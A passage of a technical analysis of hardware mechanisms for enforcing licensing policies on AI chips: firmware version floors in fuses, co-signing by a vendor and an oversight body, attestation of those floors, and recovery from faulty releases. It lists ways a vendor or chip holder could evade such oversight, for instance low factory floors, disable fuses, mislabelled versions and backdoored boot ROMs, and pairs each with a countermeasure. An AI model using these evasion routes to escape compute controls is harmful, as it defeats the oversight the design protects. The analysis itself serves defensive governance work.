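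It would be safer to omit the fuse from production chips, or to have the boot ROM ignore it once a chip has left the factory. Otherwise, the vendor could burn the fuse before locking the group. Caliptra records the fuse's state in its startup measurements, according to its CHIPS Alliance ROM specification, so an outsider could detect a burned fuse through attestation.

#### Repair and development modes

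Engineers need a way to test new chips and diagnose faulty ones. A Caliptra chip moves through states, from testing and manufacturing to production and finally to repair or scrap. It records each move in fuses and can never go back. In some of these states, engineers can control the chip's processors directly through a debug port. When they do, the firmware's signature no longer determines what the chip does.

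A chip in production normally keeps this access closed, but a signed request can open it. There can be up to eight levels of access, each with its own keys. The chip sends its identity and a random number, and the requester must return a message that covers both, signed with keys the chip recognises. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old message, and the identity stops them from using it on another chip. However, a vendor that held the keys could sign a new message for every chip a customer owned.

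The vendor and the oversight body should therefore both have to approve debug access on chips in production. Caliptra's message format might allow this without new hardware. Like the firmware, each message carries an elliptic-curve signature and a quantum-resistant one. The chip stores one hash covering both public keys and rejects the message unless both signatures are valid. The check CHIPS Alliance describes doesn't require the same organisation to hold both private keys, so the vendor could hold one and the oversight body the other.

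Splitting the keys would weaken the protection that comes from using two kinds of signature. If someone found a way to forge elliptic-curve signatures, for example, whoever held the quantum-resistant key could open the chip without the other party's approval.

The repair state needs a separate safeguard because it opens the debug ports on a chip returned to its maker. CHIPS Alliance describes this state as the end of the chip's working life, but its guide mentions nothing that would stop the chip from computing. A designer could have the chip permanently disable its main computing circuits on entering this state. Engineers could still examine much of the chip, but nobody could resell it as an unrestricted AI processor.

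These safeguards would not cover a chip that the vendor sold while it was still in the manufacturing state. In that state, anyone who knows a secret value set by the manufacturer can open debug access. The oversight body would need evidence that each chip had reached the production state before delivery.

#### New chips with a low floor

Suppose every chip in use has a floor of 3. The vendor can still make new chips with a floor of 0, and a buyer can run R3 on them. CHIPS Alliance's guide lists the version fuses among those programmed after a chip leaves the factory, so the vendor could ship such chips without bad intent. If the buyer starts R5 first, the chip raises its own floor, but a buyer who wants to avoid licensing will start R3.

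Petrie proposes raising the minimum firmware version in the factory, as NVIDIA does with the factory value on its DRIVE computers. This works only if the vendor keeps the factory value up to date and deals with chips already in warehouses, which may have left the factory before R5 existed.

Outsiders would also need a way to check which firmware a chip accepts. According to Smith, NVIDIA's revised RTX 3060s carried no new label, so a buyer could not tell from the branding whether a card would accept the old driver. For AI chips, the oversight body would have to check each chip's minimum firmware version electronically.

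### Version numbers that misdescribe the code

The vendor could build a permissive release, R7, and give it security version 5. R7 would then pass the version check on any chip with a floor of 5 or less.

Version numbers can mislead even when nobody intends them to, as happened with NVIDIA's drivers for the RTX 3060. Driver 470.05 lacked the full limit, and the later driver that restored it was numbered 466.27. NVIDIA was developing several driver branches at once, so a higher number did not always mean newer code. A rule that accepted every driver numbered 466.27 or higher would have accepted the faulty one.

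Caliptra's table of contents has a field for a Git commit hash, which identifies the exact source code the vendor built the image from. But the boot ROM cannot determine from the hash or the security version whether the code enforces a licence, so the oversight body has to establish that before it signs.

#### Source review

In a source review, the vendor gives the oversight body the human-readable code for a release. Reviewers examine every change since the last release they approved. They also trace every way the chip can start computing to confirm that none skips the licence check.

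The oversight body cannot determine what is in the finished image by reviewing the source code, because the chip runs machine code that a compiler produces from the source. The vendor could show reviewers the source for a good release and then submit an image built from something else.

#### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and uses the same tools and settings gets exactly the same image, down to the last bit. The oversight body could check a release in four steps:

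1. The vendor supplies the source, the exact versions of its tools and the build settings.
2. The oversight body reviews the source and builds the image on its own computers.
3. It compares the hash of its image with the hash of the vendor's.
4. If the hashes match, it signs the image it built itself.

Builds that no one has tampered with often fail this comparison at first, because build tools may insert the date or the name of a folder on the engineer's computer, or process files in a different order each time. The vendor has to remove these differences before the comparison is useful.

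If the vendor removes the licence check after the review and builds R7 from the altered source, the image's hash will differ from that of the oversight body's build, and the oversight body can refuse to sign. But a reproducible build proves only that the image came from the reviewed source. If the reviewers miss a vulnerability in that source, the two builds will match and the oversight body will sign a flawed release.

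The compiler is another weak point. If both parties use the same copy and it inserts a back door, they will get identical images containing that back door. The oversight body can reduce this risk by obtaining its tools independently of the vendor.

Encryption can also hinder the oversight body, which needs the decrypted code to compare the vendor's firmware with its own build. According to the CHIPS Alliance ROM specification for Caliptra, Caliptra can load encrypted firmware for its separate microcontroller and decrypt it on the chip. A vendor might want this to protect trade secrets. A vendor unwilling to hand over its source could let reviewers work on its premises, as long as they used computers that the oversight body controlled.

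The oversight body should also run each release on a chip without a licence and confirm that it halts. Journalists found the fault in NVIDIA's driver similarly, by mining with it. This test would catch a missing licence check but probably not a back door that opens only after a secret command.

### The vendor's own boot ROM

The vendor designs the boot ROM that makes all these checks. It cannot change the ROM in a chip it has already sold, but it can use a different version in the next batch. It could, for example, design a ROM that accepts a secret vendor key in place of the oversight body's signature. Reviewing the firmware would not reveal this back door, because it would be in the ROM.

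Publishing the ROM's source code, as CHIPS Alliance does for Caliptra, lets outsiders look for back doors, but they also need to know which code the manufacturer put in the chip. Caliptra has a second ROM, called Fake ROM, which engineers use to speed up testing before a chip exists. According to CHIPS Alliance, it normally skips verification of the firmware image. Manufacturers are not supposed to build it into finished products, but an outsider who had read only the standard ROM's source could not rule out that one had.

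The oversight body could build the ROM image itself and compare it with the contents of chips taken at random from the production line. Reading a ROM directly from the silicon usually requires opening and destroying the chip, so this can cover only a sample. The surrounding circuits would also need checking, since they could override a correct ROM, and they are harder to inspect.

Another remedy is to put one of the checks in a component from a different company. The external security chip on some H100 boards shows that a separate component can do this kind of check. If the oversight body chose the component's supplier and the component required the oversight body's signature, the vendor would no longer control every check. But the chip's holder could bypass or replace a separate component on the circuit board more easily than code inside the processor, so this remedy would protect better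 against a vendor acting alone than against a vendor and a customer working together.

### Whose help the vendor would need

The vendor has the most freedom in the factory, where it can set up new chips alone. After selling a chip, it generally needs the holder to install the firmware or connect to the debug port, which is not much of an obstacle when the holder also wants to escape the policy.

| What the vendor might do | Whose help it needs | What would prevent it |
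|---|---|---|
| Sell new chips with a floor low enough to run R3 | Nobody's | Checking each chip's floor before delivery |
| Sell new chips with the version check turned off | Nobody's | Leaving the disable fuse out of production chips |
| Sell new chips whose boot ROM ignores the second signature | Nobody's | Inspecting samples, or adding an independent security device |
| Publish R3 again | Nobody's | Nothing, but R3 will not run on chips with a floor of 3 |
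| Get R3 running on a sold chip with a floor of 2 | The chip's holder | Raising the floor to 3 |
| Get permissive firmware running on a chip that checks only the vendor's signature | The chip's holder | Replacing the chip |
| Replace an early stage of firmware that needs only the vendor's signature | The chip's holder | Requiring both signatures on all code after the boot ROM |
| Open debug access on a sold chip with its own keys | The chip's holder | Requiring the oversight body's approval as well |
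| Turn off the version check on a sold chip | The chip's holder, if the fuse is still unlocked | Locking the fuse in the factory |
| Get a new permissive release accepted where every stage needs both signatures | The oversight body, which must sign it | Source review and reproducible builds before signing |
| Bring R3 back on a chip with a floor of 3 | The oversight body, which must sign it again under a higher version | Refusing to sign |

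## How the oversight body learns what floor a chip holds

Suppose the vendor and the oversight body publish R5 and agree that every chip should have a floor of 3. Each chip's floor stays the same until someone installs R5 on it or delivers an order to raise the floor, so months later one data centre might hold chips with floors of 3, 2 and 1. The signers therefore need evidence from each chip to learn its floor.

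Chips sold before the policy firmware existed are the hardest case. Their owners can keep computing on R1 or R2 without contacting the oversight body. Even if R1 has reporting code, the vendor wrote it before anyone planned to check the floor, and may have left the floor out of the report. R5 could report the floor, but an owner who prefers R1 has no reason to install R5.

Petrie wants regulators to confirm through attestation that each floor has risen, but he doubts that existing chips can supply the evidence. If attestation reports lack the floor value, he writes, it "could hopefully be added as another field". He rates this evidence as medium in importance and rollback protection itself as high. The medium rating is reasonable for new chips, because the factory can set their floor, but too low for chips already sold, because their floor depends on their owners.

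### Attestation step by step

Attestation is an exchange between a chip and a verifier, the computer that checks the chip's report.

1. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number it has not used before.
2. The chip gathers facts about itself, including hashes of its firmware, which engineers call measurements. It adds the nonce and signs the report with a private key that no other chip has.
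3. The verifier follows a chain of certificates linking the chip's key to the vendor, then uses the matching public key to check the signature.
4. It confirms that the report contains the nonce it sent, so the owner cannot have replayed an old report.
5. It compares the measurements with the expected values for genuine firmware.

The exchange does not need a live connection. An owner could carry the nonce into an isolated data centre as a file and carry the report out the same way.

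The chain on NVIDIA's processors has five certificates, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the processors' confidential-computing mode. The chip derives its signing key from measurements of certain firmware and a secret in its fuses. The verifier reads the driver and card-firmware versions from the report, then fetches the reference files for those versions.

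A chip running old firmware can pass this comparison. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* has verifiers request a separate file for each firmware version, so old firmware is compared with the file for that old version. NVIDIA can revoke the certificate behind an old file, and its verification software would detect the revocation. If NVIDIA has not done so, the oversight body has to set its own minimum version.

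The oversight body also needs its own source of expected values. NVIDIA maintains the central repository of reference files for its processors. Intel runs a separate verification service, but it is designed to rely on NVIDIA's service to check NVIDIA processors against NVIDIA's values. If the oversight body relied on NVIDIA's repository, the vendor would decide which firmware was acceptable. For co-signed releases, the body could use the hashes from its own reproducible builds.

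The vendor usually certifies the chip's key as well, so a dishonest vendor could certify a key that never belonged to a chip and use it to sign false reports. A thief who extracted a real chip's key could also sign false reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies this theft as the main security problem for chips that report their location, and the problem applies equally to chips that report their floor.

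Caliptra partly remedies this by letting a buyer burn new random values into two 16-byte groups of fuses, which gives the chip a new identity key. According to CHIPS Alliance, someone who stole the chip's factory secret before delivery could not derive this key. The oversight body could register the new key while it held the chip, and afterwards trust only reports that trace back to that key.

### The running version, the stored floor and the check

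The oversight body needs three facts in each report: the security version of the firmware now running, the floor stored in the fuses, and whether the chip's version check is enabled. A chip running R5 with its floor still at 1 would pass any test of its running version, but its owner could return to R1. The owner of a chip with a floor of 3 and the check turned off could also return to R1, unless the chip required the second signature that R1 lacks.

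A report of the running version is reliable only for the moment it is made. An owner could run R1 for a month, start R5 to answer a challenge, and go back to R1 that afternoon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to show that firmware has stayed in place, including a secure hardware counter that detects swaps, randomly timed challenges that require a fast reply, and electricity meters that show continuous operation. Caliptra keeps a cumulative record of the firmware it has run, but the record restarts whenever the chip powers up from cold.

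The floor is easier to monitor. Because it cannot fall, a genuine report that the floor is at least 3 stays true for the life of the chip. One report is therefore enough, provided nobody can later turn off the check.

It is also safer for the boot ROM to read the floor from the fuses and record it for the report before any updatable firmware runs. If R3 filled in the value itself, an owner who could exploit a flaw in R3 might make it report a floor of 3 on a chip whose floor was 2.

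### What current chips report

| Product | Running version | Floor | Whether the version check is enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA AI processors | Driver and card-firmware versions | Not among the published claims | Not among the published claims |
| NVIDIA ConnectX-8 network card | Security versions | Minimum security versions | No separate entry |
| AMD server processors with SEV-SNP | Current version | Committed version, the nearest equivalent | No separate field |
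| Caliptra core firmware | Security version | Fuse value | Yes, within a hash |

#### NVIDIA

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the claims that NVIDIA's verification software produces from a processor's report. They include the driver and card-firmware versions, whether the nonce matched, whether the measurements matched, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. None of them gives a minimum version, and the secure-boot claim does not show that the chip enforces one, because a chip can check signatures without comparing versions.

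The floor could still affect one of the underlying measurements without being listed by name. The measurements do reflect some fuses. Some Hopper processors can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by burning fuses, and NVIDIA warns that drivers older than 550.127.05 do not recognise the change, so attestation fails. But such a measurement is of little use to an outsider who does not know which fuses it covers. On the public evidence, Petrie's doubt was justified for NVIDIA's AI processors.

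NVIDIA has since shown that adding the field is practical by including it in reports from a different product, its ConnectX-8 network card. *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* reports that position 18 was empty in version 1.2.0 of the card's measurement list. In version 1.3.0, it holds the minimum security versions for three pieces of firmware, alongside entries for the versions now running. NVIDIA leaves the minimums out of its reference file, so each verifier has to decide what minimum to require.

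#### AMD

AMD's SEV-SNP technology protects virtual machines on its server processors from the machine's operator. These processors are not AI chips, but their reports contain more information about rollback than those of NVIDIA's AI processors. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines a report with both a current and a committed version, each of which lists separate security versions for components such as the bootloader. The committed version is the floor, because the firmware rejects any update whose security version is below it. It can lag behind the current version, and a verifier that looked only at the current version would then overestimate the floor.

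AMD also ties the signing key to the firmware version. A chip can derive the keys for its current and earlier versions but not for later ones, so old firmware cannot sign a report with a newer version's key. The operator can choose an older version's key, or turn on an option that leaves the report unsigned, but neither makes the firmware look newer than it is.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, describes a more recent report format with two fields that show which vulnerability fixes were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now. The oversight body could use a similar field on an AI chip to check whether the licensing hole was closed, instead of relying on the vendor's version numbers.

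#### Caliptra

Caliptra provides all three facts for its core firmware. Its ROM issues a certificate that contains the floor from the fuses and the firmware's security version. The certificate also contains a hash of several settings, including the fuse that turns off the version check. The verifier cannot read that fuse from the hash, but it can compute the hash expected if the fuse is unburned and the other settings are as expected. If the certificate's hash matches, the check is enabled.

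The ROM also records an "effective" floor in a measurement register. This value is 0 if the check is off, so a chip with a burned disable fuse can't appear to enforce a floor of 3. But the certificate covers only the floor for Caliptra's core firmware, not the separate floors for other components.

### Floors that a verifier enforces

A verifier can enforce a minimum version without burning a fuse by refusing to serve chips that report an older one. A licence issuer could require R5 or later before sending the next licence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that need periodic authorisation from the provider of the computing power, which would let that provider refuse chips in the same way. The minimum would be a rule in the provider's records, so the provider could lower it the same day if a new release proved faulty.

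AMD already lets customers set a comparable rule. The owner of a virtual machine can attach a policy that includes the minimum firmware version the virtual machine will run on. If the virtual machine moves to another computer, the policy moves with it, and the firmware on that computer enforces it. The policy protects only that virtual machine and does not stop the processor from running older firmware for other customers.

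| | Floor in fuses | Floor enforced by a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone lower it? | No | Yes, by changing the verifier's rule |
| Does it work on an offline chip? | Yes, at every start once someone has raised it | Only when the owner next needs something from the verifier |
| Who controls it? | Whoever can authorise a raise, though the chip's holder may be able to block delivery | Whoever runs the verifier |
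| What does it do to a chip running R1? | Stops R1 from starting again | Nothing, if the owner needs no licence or other service |

The last row shows the main weakness of a verifier's floor under a usage policy. A rule based on the running version is also easy to evade, because an owner could start R5 only when the issuer asks for a report.

The issuer would do better to require proof of the stored floor. If it sent licences only to chips that reported a floor of 3 with the check enabled, an owner would have to give up R1 permanently before receiving the first one. This would push owners to burn the fuses, but it would lose the reversibility that made a verifier's floor attractive. The issuer could limit that drawback by accepting any chip running R5 at first, and requiring the higher floor once R5 had proved reliable.

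A regulator that issues licences can set a verifier's floor without the vendor's consent. But if the vendor runs the verification service, it can lower that floor without telling anyone. The oversight body should therefore run its own verifier, or at least receive the signed reports and check them itself.

### An illustrative fleet of 10,000 chips

The numbers in this example are invented. Before licensing existed, a company bought 10,000 chips whose boot ROM checks only the vendor's signature. The vendor has given the oversight body each chip's identity and public key. R5 reports all three facts, and the oversight body challenges every chip some months after R5 is released.

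| Chips | Answer | Able to start R1? |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | Running R5, floor of 3, check enabled | No |
| 700 | Running R5, floor of 1, check enabled | Yes |
| 300 | None | Unknown |

The oversight body can conclude that the 9,000 chips will refuse R1 to R4 at every future start, as long as nobody can turn off the check or defeat it physically. It does not need to ask about their floor again unless it wants a higher one. It cannot conclude that the chips will always enforce the policy, because R5 may have an undiscovered vulnerability and the chips would still accept a new permissive release that the vendor signed alone.

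The 700 chips were running R5 when they sent their reports. The reports do not show what the chips ran the day before, and their owner can restart any of them with R1. The floor may be low because the boot software postponed burning the fuses at an unsuitable voltage or temperature, as it can on NVIDIA's DRIVE computers, so a low floor does not prove bad faith. The oversight body could ask for another report after a restart and withhold licences from any chip whose floor had not risen. An owner who had overlooked the problem would then fix it, but one who wanted to run R1 could still load it and stop answering.

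The oversight body knows nothing about the firmware on the 300 silent chips. Some may be broken, in storage or cut off from the network, and others may be running R1 or have left the company. Unlike silence, a failed attestation shows that the chip responded. The failure may have an innocent cause, such as the memory repairs on Hopper.

The company could truthfully announce that 97% of its chips had reported running R5. The oversight body should instead use 90%, the share it knows cannot return to R1, because the other 1,000 chips could all be computing without licences tomorrow.

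A visit might resolve the silent cases, which more challenges will not do. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technical verification that is not yet feasible. An inspector could connect to a silent chip directly, request a report, and try to start R1 on it. If 30 of the 300 chips were running R1, inspecting 30 chosen at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Such an inspection works only if the company can produce whichever chips the inspector selects. A missing chip would be more worrying than a silent one, because the company could no longer explain the silence as a network fault or a machine in storage.

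## Recovering from a faulty release when the floor cannot go down

When a firmware update causes trouble, the usual repair is to reinstall the previous release, which has valid signatures and has already worked on the same machines. But a version floor stops owners from reinstalling old releases, whether they want to keep their jobs from crashing or to escape a usage policy.

Intel relied on rollback to recover from a faulty release in January 2018. It had issued new microcode, the code that controls how a processor carries out instructions, to fix a security flaw called Spectre. Some computers with the new microcode began restarting unexpectedly. *Intel Identifies Cause of Reboot Issue* (Nestor, 2018) reports that Intel asked computer makers and operating-system vendors to replace the update, numbered 20180108, with the previous year's version. Dark Reading's *Intel Says to Stop Applying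 Problematic Spectre, Meltdown Patch* dates Intel's first advisory to 11 January. On 22 January, Intel announced that it had found the cause on its Broadwell and Haswell processors. It advised everyone from cloud companies to end users to stop installing the current version, according to the statement quoted in Firmware Security's *Intel* (2018).

The older microcode lacked the Spectre fix, so reverting to it meant accepting a known vulnerability. If the faulty microcode had raised a floor in fuses when it first ran, the older version would no longer have loaded, and customers would have had to tolerate the restarts until Intel finished a corrected version. Fortune (2018) reports that Intel released the patches after months of development, so long preparation does not remove the need to be able to revert.

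Intel soon had an early version of a fix, but MCPmag (2018) pointed out that users would still have to wait for computer makers to test it. On a co-signed AI chip, the oversight body's signature would add a similar wait.

### Reissuing the last good release

An owner whose long jobs halt under R6 can reinstall R5 if the chip's floor is still 3, but not if it is already 4. In that case, the vendor's quickest repair is to change the security version of R5's code from 3 to 4 and issue it as a new release, R7. (This R7 enforces the policy, unlike the permissive R7 in an earlier example.) Engineers call this rolling forward, because the chip gets its old behaviour back from a newer release.

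Both parties must sign R7, even though they have already approved its code, because their signatures also cover the security version. If each signer had its own floor, both would still have to sign again, but only the vendor's number would have to change, because R5 and R6 share the same oversight version.

The oversight body can check R7 quickly with a reproducible build, because it has already reviewed R5's source and only the version number has changed. R8, a corrected version of R6, takes longer because the vendor must find the bug and the oversight body must review new code. The delays below are invented and are counted from the day the first customer reports a halted job.

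| Step | Return to R5 (floor at 3) | R7: R5's code at version 4 | R8: R6 with the bug fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor prepares, tests and signs | – | 4 days | 14 days |
| Oversight body checks and signs | – | 3 days | 7 days |
| Owner installs | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 1 day | 8 days | 22 days |

A company with 10,000 chips would wait seven days longer for R7 than for a return to R5, and could lose up to 70,000 chip-days of long jobs. The oversight body could cut the total to five days by building and testing R7 at the same time as the vendor. But if the body took two weeks to assemble the people who hold its signing key, R7 would take almost as long as R8. The same delay would be more dangerous for an urgent security patch, and a signer that refused to sign could block the repair.

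The vendor also has to choose R7's version number. Version 4 passes the floor and burns no more fuses. R6 stays loadable, which does no harm because R6 enforces the policy. If R6 had a licensing flaw, the two parties should give R7 version 5 and raise the floor to 5 so that no owner could keep using R6.

R7 also has to cope with data that R6 left behind. According to the public draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, which the US standards agency NIST finalized in 2018, updated code should be able to use data written by a different version, convert it, or at least reset it to default values.

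Resetting stored data would be a mistake for a licensing scheme. If R6 stored the record of used licences in a new format and R7 cleared it, owners could use their old licences again. The vendor and the oversight body should therefore test R7 on chips that have already run R6, instead of relying on tests of R5's code alone.

R7 has one advantage over a return to R5. If a chip derives secret keys from the security version, as Caliptra does, R7 could read data that R6 had protected with a version 4 key, because R7 is also at version 4, but R5 could not.

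### When going back removes the rule

The oversight body loses nothing when chips return from R6 to R5, because R5 enforces the policy equally well. But if R5 had the halting bug, the last good releases would be R3 and R4, which let owners compute without a licence. Rolling back, the usual repair, would then undo the policy, even though the bug has nothing to do with licensing.

Relabelling would not solve this, because R3's code has the same hole whatever its version number. The vendor would instead have to add the licensing fix to R4 and leave out R5's other changes. This is much easier if the vendor develops the fix separately from the start, and a release that only closes the hole also has fewer ways to go wrong.

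Faulty policy code can be too strict or too lenient. If it is too strict, it rejects valid licences and the chips halt. The owners complain at once, and the vendor wants to get the chips running again. The most awkward case is a fault in R3, the first policy release, because the only earlier releases, R1 and R2, have no policy, and a chip that requires both signatures won't run them. The regulator might be able to help without new firmware, for example by issuing licences in a form that the faulty code accepts.

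If the code is too lenient, the chips keep running without licences and the owners have no reason to complain. Someone has to find the fault by testing, as journalists did with NVIDIA's mining limiter. Going back to a stricter release would help the oversight body, but the owners would not want to.

| Fault | What the previous releases do | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|
| R6 halts long jobs | R5 enforces the policy | Return to R5, or issue R7 at version 4 |
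| R5 halts long jobs | R3 and R4 allow computing without a licence | Add only the licensing fix to R4 and issue it at version 3 |
| R3 rejects valid licences | R1 and R2 have no policy | Correct R3, or issue licences that it accepts |
| R6 accepts chips without licences | R5 enforces the policy | Issue R5's code at version 5 and raise the floor to 5 |

An owner could also falsely report a fault to get an older release back, and the oversight body would have to judge the report without knowing much about the owner's machines. It can largely avoid having to make that judgment by never offering a release with a known security hole as a repair, because the owner would then gain nothing by inventing a fault.

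### Waiting before raising the floor

Raising the floor can cause failures even when the new software works. In August 2024 Microsoft distributed a Windows security update that applied a Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT) setting. The setting blocks old boot programs with known vulnerabilities, so it has much the same purpose as a version floor. Microsoft (2024) says it meant to exclude computers set up to start either Windows or Linux, but its detection missed some customised setups. Some of these computers then failed to start Linux and displayed the message "Something has gone seriously wrong".

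The September update and later ones left out the settings that had caused the problem. Administrators of computers that ran only Windows could still apply the block by changing a setting, so raising the floor in effect became voluntary instead of automatic. If the SBAT floor had been stored in fuses, this change would have protected only the computers that had not yet installed the August update.

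Microsoft had also warned that older Linux installation images might stop working, and told users to ask their Linux vendor for newer ones. Microsoft therefore depended on other companies to replace the software it had blocked. On a co-signed chip, the party that raises the floor also depends on another party, because any further release needs both signatures.

Several methods postpone raising the floor until the new release has been shown to work. Older releases remain loadable in the meantime, and the risk depends mainly on which ones they are. Leaving R5 available while owners try R6 is harmless, but leaving R3 available while they try R5 keeps the licensing hole open.

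#### A trial period

The simplest method is to publish R6, leave the floor at 3, and raise it to 4 after some weeks without serious faults. In Intel's case, customers reported the restarts within days, and Intel announced the cause about two weeks after the date in the update's number. A month's trial would have kept the older microcode available throughout. A fault that appears only in very long jobs, or on an unusual batch of chips, could take longer to find.

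A trial is much riskier when the new release closes a licensing hole. Anyone with copies of R3 and R5 can compare them to find what the vendor changed, so the hole becomes easier to exploit just as the trial begins. All releases at or above the old floor stay loadable until the trial ends. If the vendor has to send the order that ends the trial, it can keep R3 available by delaying that order, though the chip's holder would still have to install R3.

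Without a trusted clock, the chip cannot end the trial on a set date. It could instead count clock cycles while the new release runs, as Petrie's licence meter does. At his example speed of 1.7 billion cycles per second, 14 days of continuous use is about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. But an owner could stop the count by returning to the old release. The licence issuer could more reliably set a date after which it sends licences only to chips with the higher floor, though this would not affect an owner who was already running R3 without a licence.

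Chips that raise the floor automatically at the first start, as Caliptra does for its core firmware, leave no room for a trial.

The two signers could get around this by issuing R6 twice. The first edition would have version 3, so running it would leave the floor at 3 and R5 available. After the trial, they would issue the same code at version 4, and the floor would rise when an owner started it. They could review and sign both editions together and hold back the second. If the vendor published the second edition early, the trial would end early for owners who installed it, but this would not bring back any permissive firmware.

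#### A floor that lags behind

A release can also set a floor lower than its own version, as Caliptra allows for individual components. CHIPS Alliance suggests this for staged rollouts, in which some machines receive a release before others. As a simple rule, every release could set the floor one version below its own.

| Newest release started | Its version | Floor it sets | Older releases still loadable |
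|---|---|---|---|
| R5 | 3 | 2 | R3 and R4 |
| R6 | 4 | 3 | R5 |

This works well for R6, because the owner can return to R5 but not to anything older. It works badly for R5, because R3 and R4 stay available until the owner starts a release at version 4. If the vendor raised the security version every six months, the hole would stay open for at least six months after the repair. The vendor could extend that period without breaking any rule, by postponing R6 or giving it version 3.

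The signers should therefore choose the floor separately for each release. R5 and R6 could both set a floor of 3, so R3 and R4 would be shut out as soon as an owner started R5. Once R6 had proved reliable, the signers could reissue the same code with a floor of 4. That requires another pair of signatures and another installation on every chip, so it makes sense to combine the change with the next ordinary update.

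#### Two copies

NVIDIA's rule for DRIVE computers raises the floor only to the lower version of the two stored copies. This creates a trial period that needs no date or message and lasts as long as one copy is older than the other.

| Step | Copy A | Copy B | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | R5 | R5 | 3 |
| The owner installs R6 as copy B and starts it | R5 | R6 | 3 |
| If R6 halts a job, the owner restarts from copy A | R5 | R6 | 3 |
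| If R6 proves reliable, the owner installs it as copy A too | R6 | R6 | 4 |

In this example, the owner would have to switch copies by hand, because the boot software would not detect the fault. R6 starts normally and fails only hours into a job.

This method needs extra storage, and it lets the chip's holder prolong the trial indefinitely by keeping R3 as the second copy. The vendor cannot prolong the trial alone, but it could advise customers to leave the old copy in place.

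NVIDIA's boot software reports the status of the fuses to the operating system. One status means the inactive copy's version matches the fuses, which would explain why the floor has not risen. Others mean that the software burned the fuses, that it tried and failed, or that the customer has not burned the opt-in fuse. This would help an honest operator find chips that someone forgot to finish updating. An oversight body could not rely on it, because the holder controls the operating system and could change the reported status.

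#### Running a release before committing to it

AMD's SEV-SNP firmware keeps the running version separate from the committed version, so an operator can try a release first and give up the old one later. The operator acts through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a server. AMD gives the example of a server on version 1.51.1 whose operator wants to try 1.51.21:

1. The hypervisor installs 1.51.21 with a command called `DOWNLOAD_FIRMWARE_EX`. The running version becomes 1.51.21, but the committed version stays at 1.51.1. AMD calls the new firmware provisional.
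2. If the new firmware works, the hypervisor sends `SNP_COMMIT`. The committed version becomes 1.51.21, and the operator can no longer go back.
3. If it does not work, the hypervisor installs 1.51.1 again.

While 1.51.21 is provisional, the firmware will accept only one older release, 1.51.1. This is stricter than an ordinary floor. If an AI chip followed AMD's rule and had committed to R5, its owner could try R6 and return to R5, but could not use the trial to load R3 or R4.

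AMD also protects data during the trial. Provisional firmware can do everything committed firmware can, except derive keys for versions above the committed one, so the older release can derive the same keys after a rollback. AMD also guarantees that the firmware can always convert its records of running virtual machines back to the committed version's format, and a licence record would need the same guarantee.

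If the new firmware detects that it cannot proceed safely, it automatically tries to restore the committed version. If that also fails, AMD recommends restarting the machine. Automatic restoration would not help with R6, because its fault appears only after the firmware has started and accepted work.

AMD requires the operator to commit the current firmware before upgrading again, so the operator cannot try a second release while the first is still provisional. If R7 arrived while R6 was provisional, it would be better to return to R5 and upgrade from there. Committing R6 just to install R7 would remove the option of returning to R5 before anyone had tested R7 on that machine.

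AMD's rule has two gaps when applied to a usage policy. First, it sets no deadline for committing, so a holder who had committed to R3 could try R5 and keep the right to return to R3 indefinitely. Second, AMD lets an update commit itself automatically, but the hypervisor controls that option. On an AI chip, the licence issuer could refuse licences to chips that had not committed to R5 by a certain date.

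The other gap concerns restarts. AMD's commands replace firmware on a running machine, but the owner of an AI chip could write an old image to flash memory and restart. To prevent this, the boot ROM would also have to check the committed version, and the chip would have to store that version where the owner could not change it.

### Preparing a repair in advance

#### A recovery image signed beforehand

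The signers could approve R7 at the same time as R6, before anyone knows whether R6 has a fault. R7 would then serve as a recovery image, which is firmware kept in reserve in case the main copy fails. If R6 turned out to halt long jobs, the owner could install R7 the same day. This would cut the wait in the earlier timeline from eight days to one, even with the floor at 4.

This approach adds another release to test and sign each time the security version goes up, because a floor of 5 would rule out R7 too. The signers should not give R7 a very high security version to make it last longer. If R7 had version 50 and someone later found a licensing hole in R5's code, the signers would have to raise the floor to 51 to block R7. At version 4, a floor of 5 would be enough. The vendor could publish R7 whenever it liked, but installing it would free owners from the policy only if R5's code had such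 a hole.

The recovery image can be stored on the board beside the chip. Microchip's *Recovery from the Latest Firmware Version* describes keeping the latest release in the storage area normally used for incoming updates and blocking all writes to that area until someone authorises a new download. The device can then repair a damaged main copy without using a network.

NIST's draft requires that a device remain recoverable after an attack that corrupts only its main firmware. The device must be able to obtain a genuine image and must protect any image it stores locally from unauthorised changes. The draft also warns that an administrator's recovery rules might specify the same vulnerable version that an attacker has just exploited, so the device could be attacked and recovered repeatedly.

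The draft is stricter about updates than about recovery. An update mechanism "shall" be able to prevent unauthorised rollback to an earlier version with a security weakness, whereas the recovery process "should" protect against such rollback and should make it easy to reach a recent version, in several stages if necessary. This leeway makes sense when the owner wants the device to be secure. But an owner who wants to escape a usage policy could deliberately damage R5 so that the chip restores R3 from its recovery image. The chip must therefore check recovery images against the same floor and the same two signatures as any other firmware.

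NIST's draft also describes a local update procedure that lets an administrator install an earlier version on a device that normally forbids rollback. The administrator must be physically present, for example to press a button, which keeps out attackers on the network. The draft notes that the procedure is vulnerable to a rogue administrator. On an AI chip under a usage policy, the person at the machine usually works for the company the policy restricts, so the designers should leave this procedure out.

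PSA Certified's *Implementing the 10 Security Goals*, guidance from a security certification scheme for connected devices, says that, in general, rollback should be possible for recovery, but only with authorisation. For a co-signed chip, the natural way to authorise it is for both parties to sign the old code again. R7 meets that condition without lowering the floor.

#### A mode that only accepts updates

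A recovery image does not have to do the chip's normal work. Microchip's *Mutable Code/Data Recovery* notes that it could be a limited version of the firmware that only lets the system start an update. Some of AMD's older processors enter a similar state when they cannot return to the committed version automatically, and then only the command that installs firmware will succeed.

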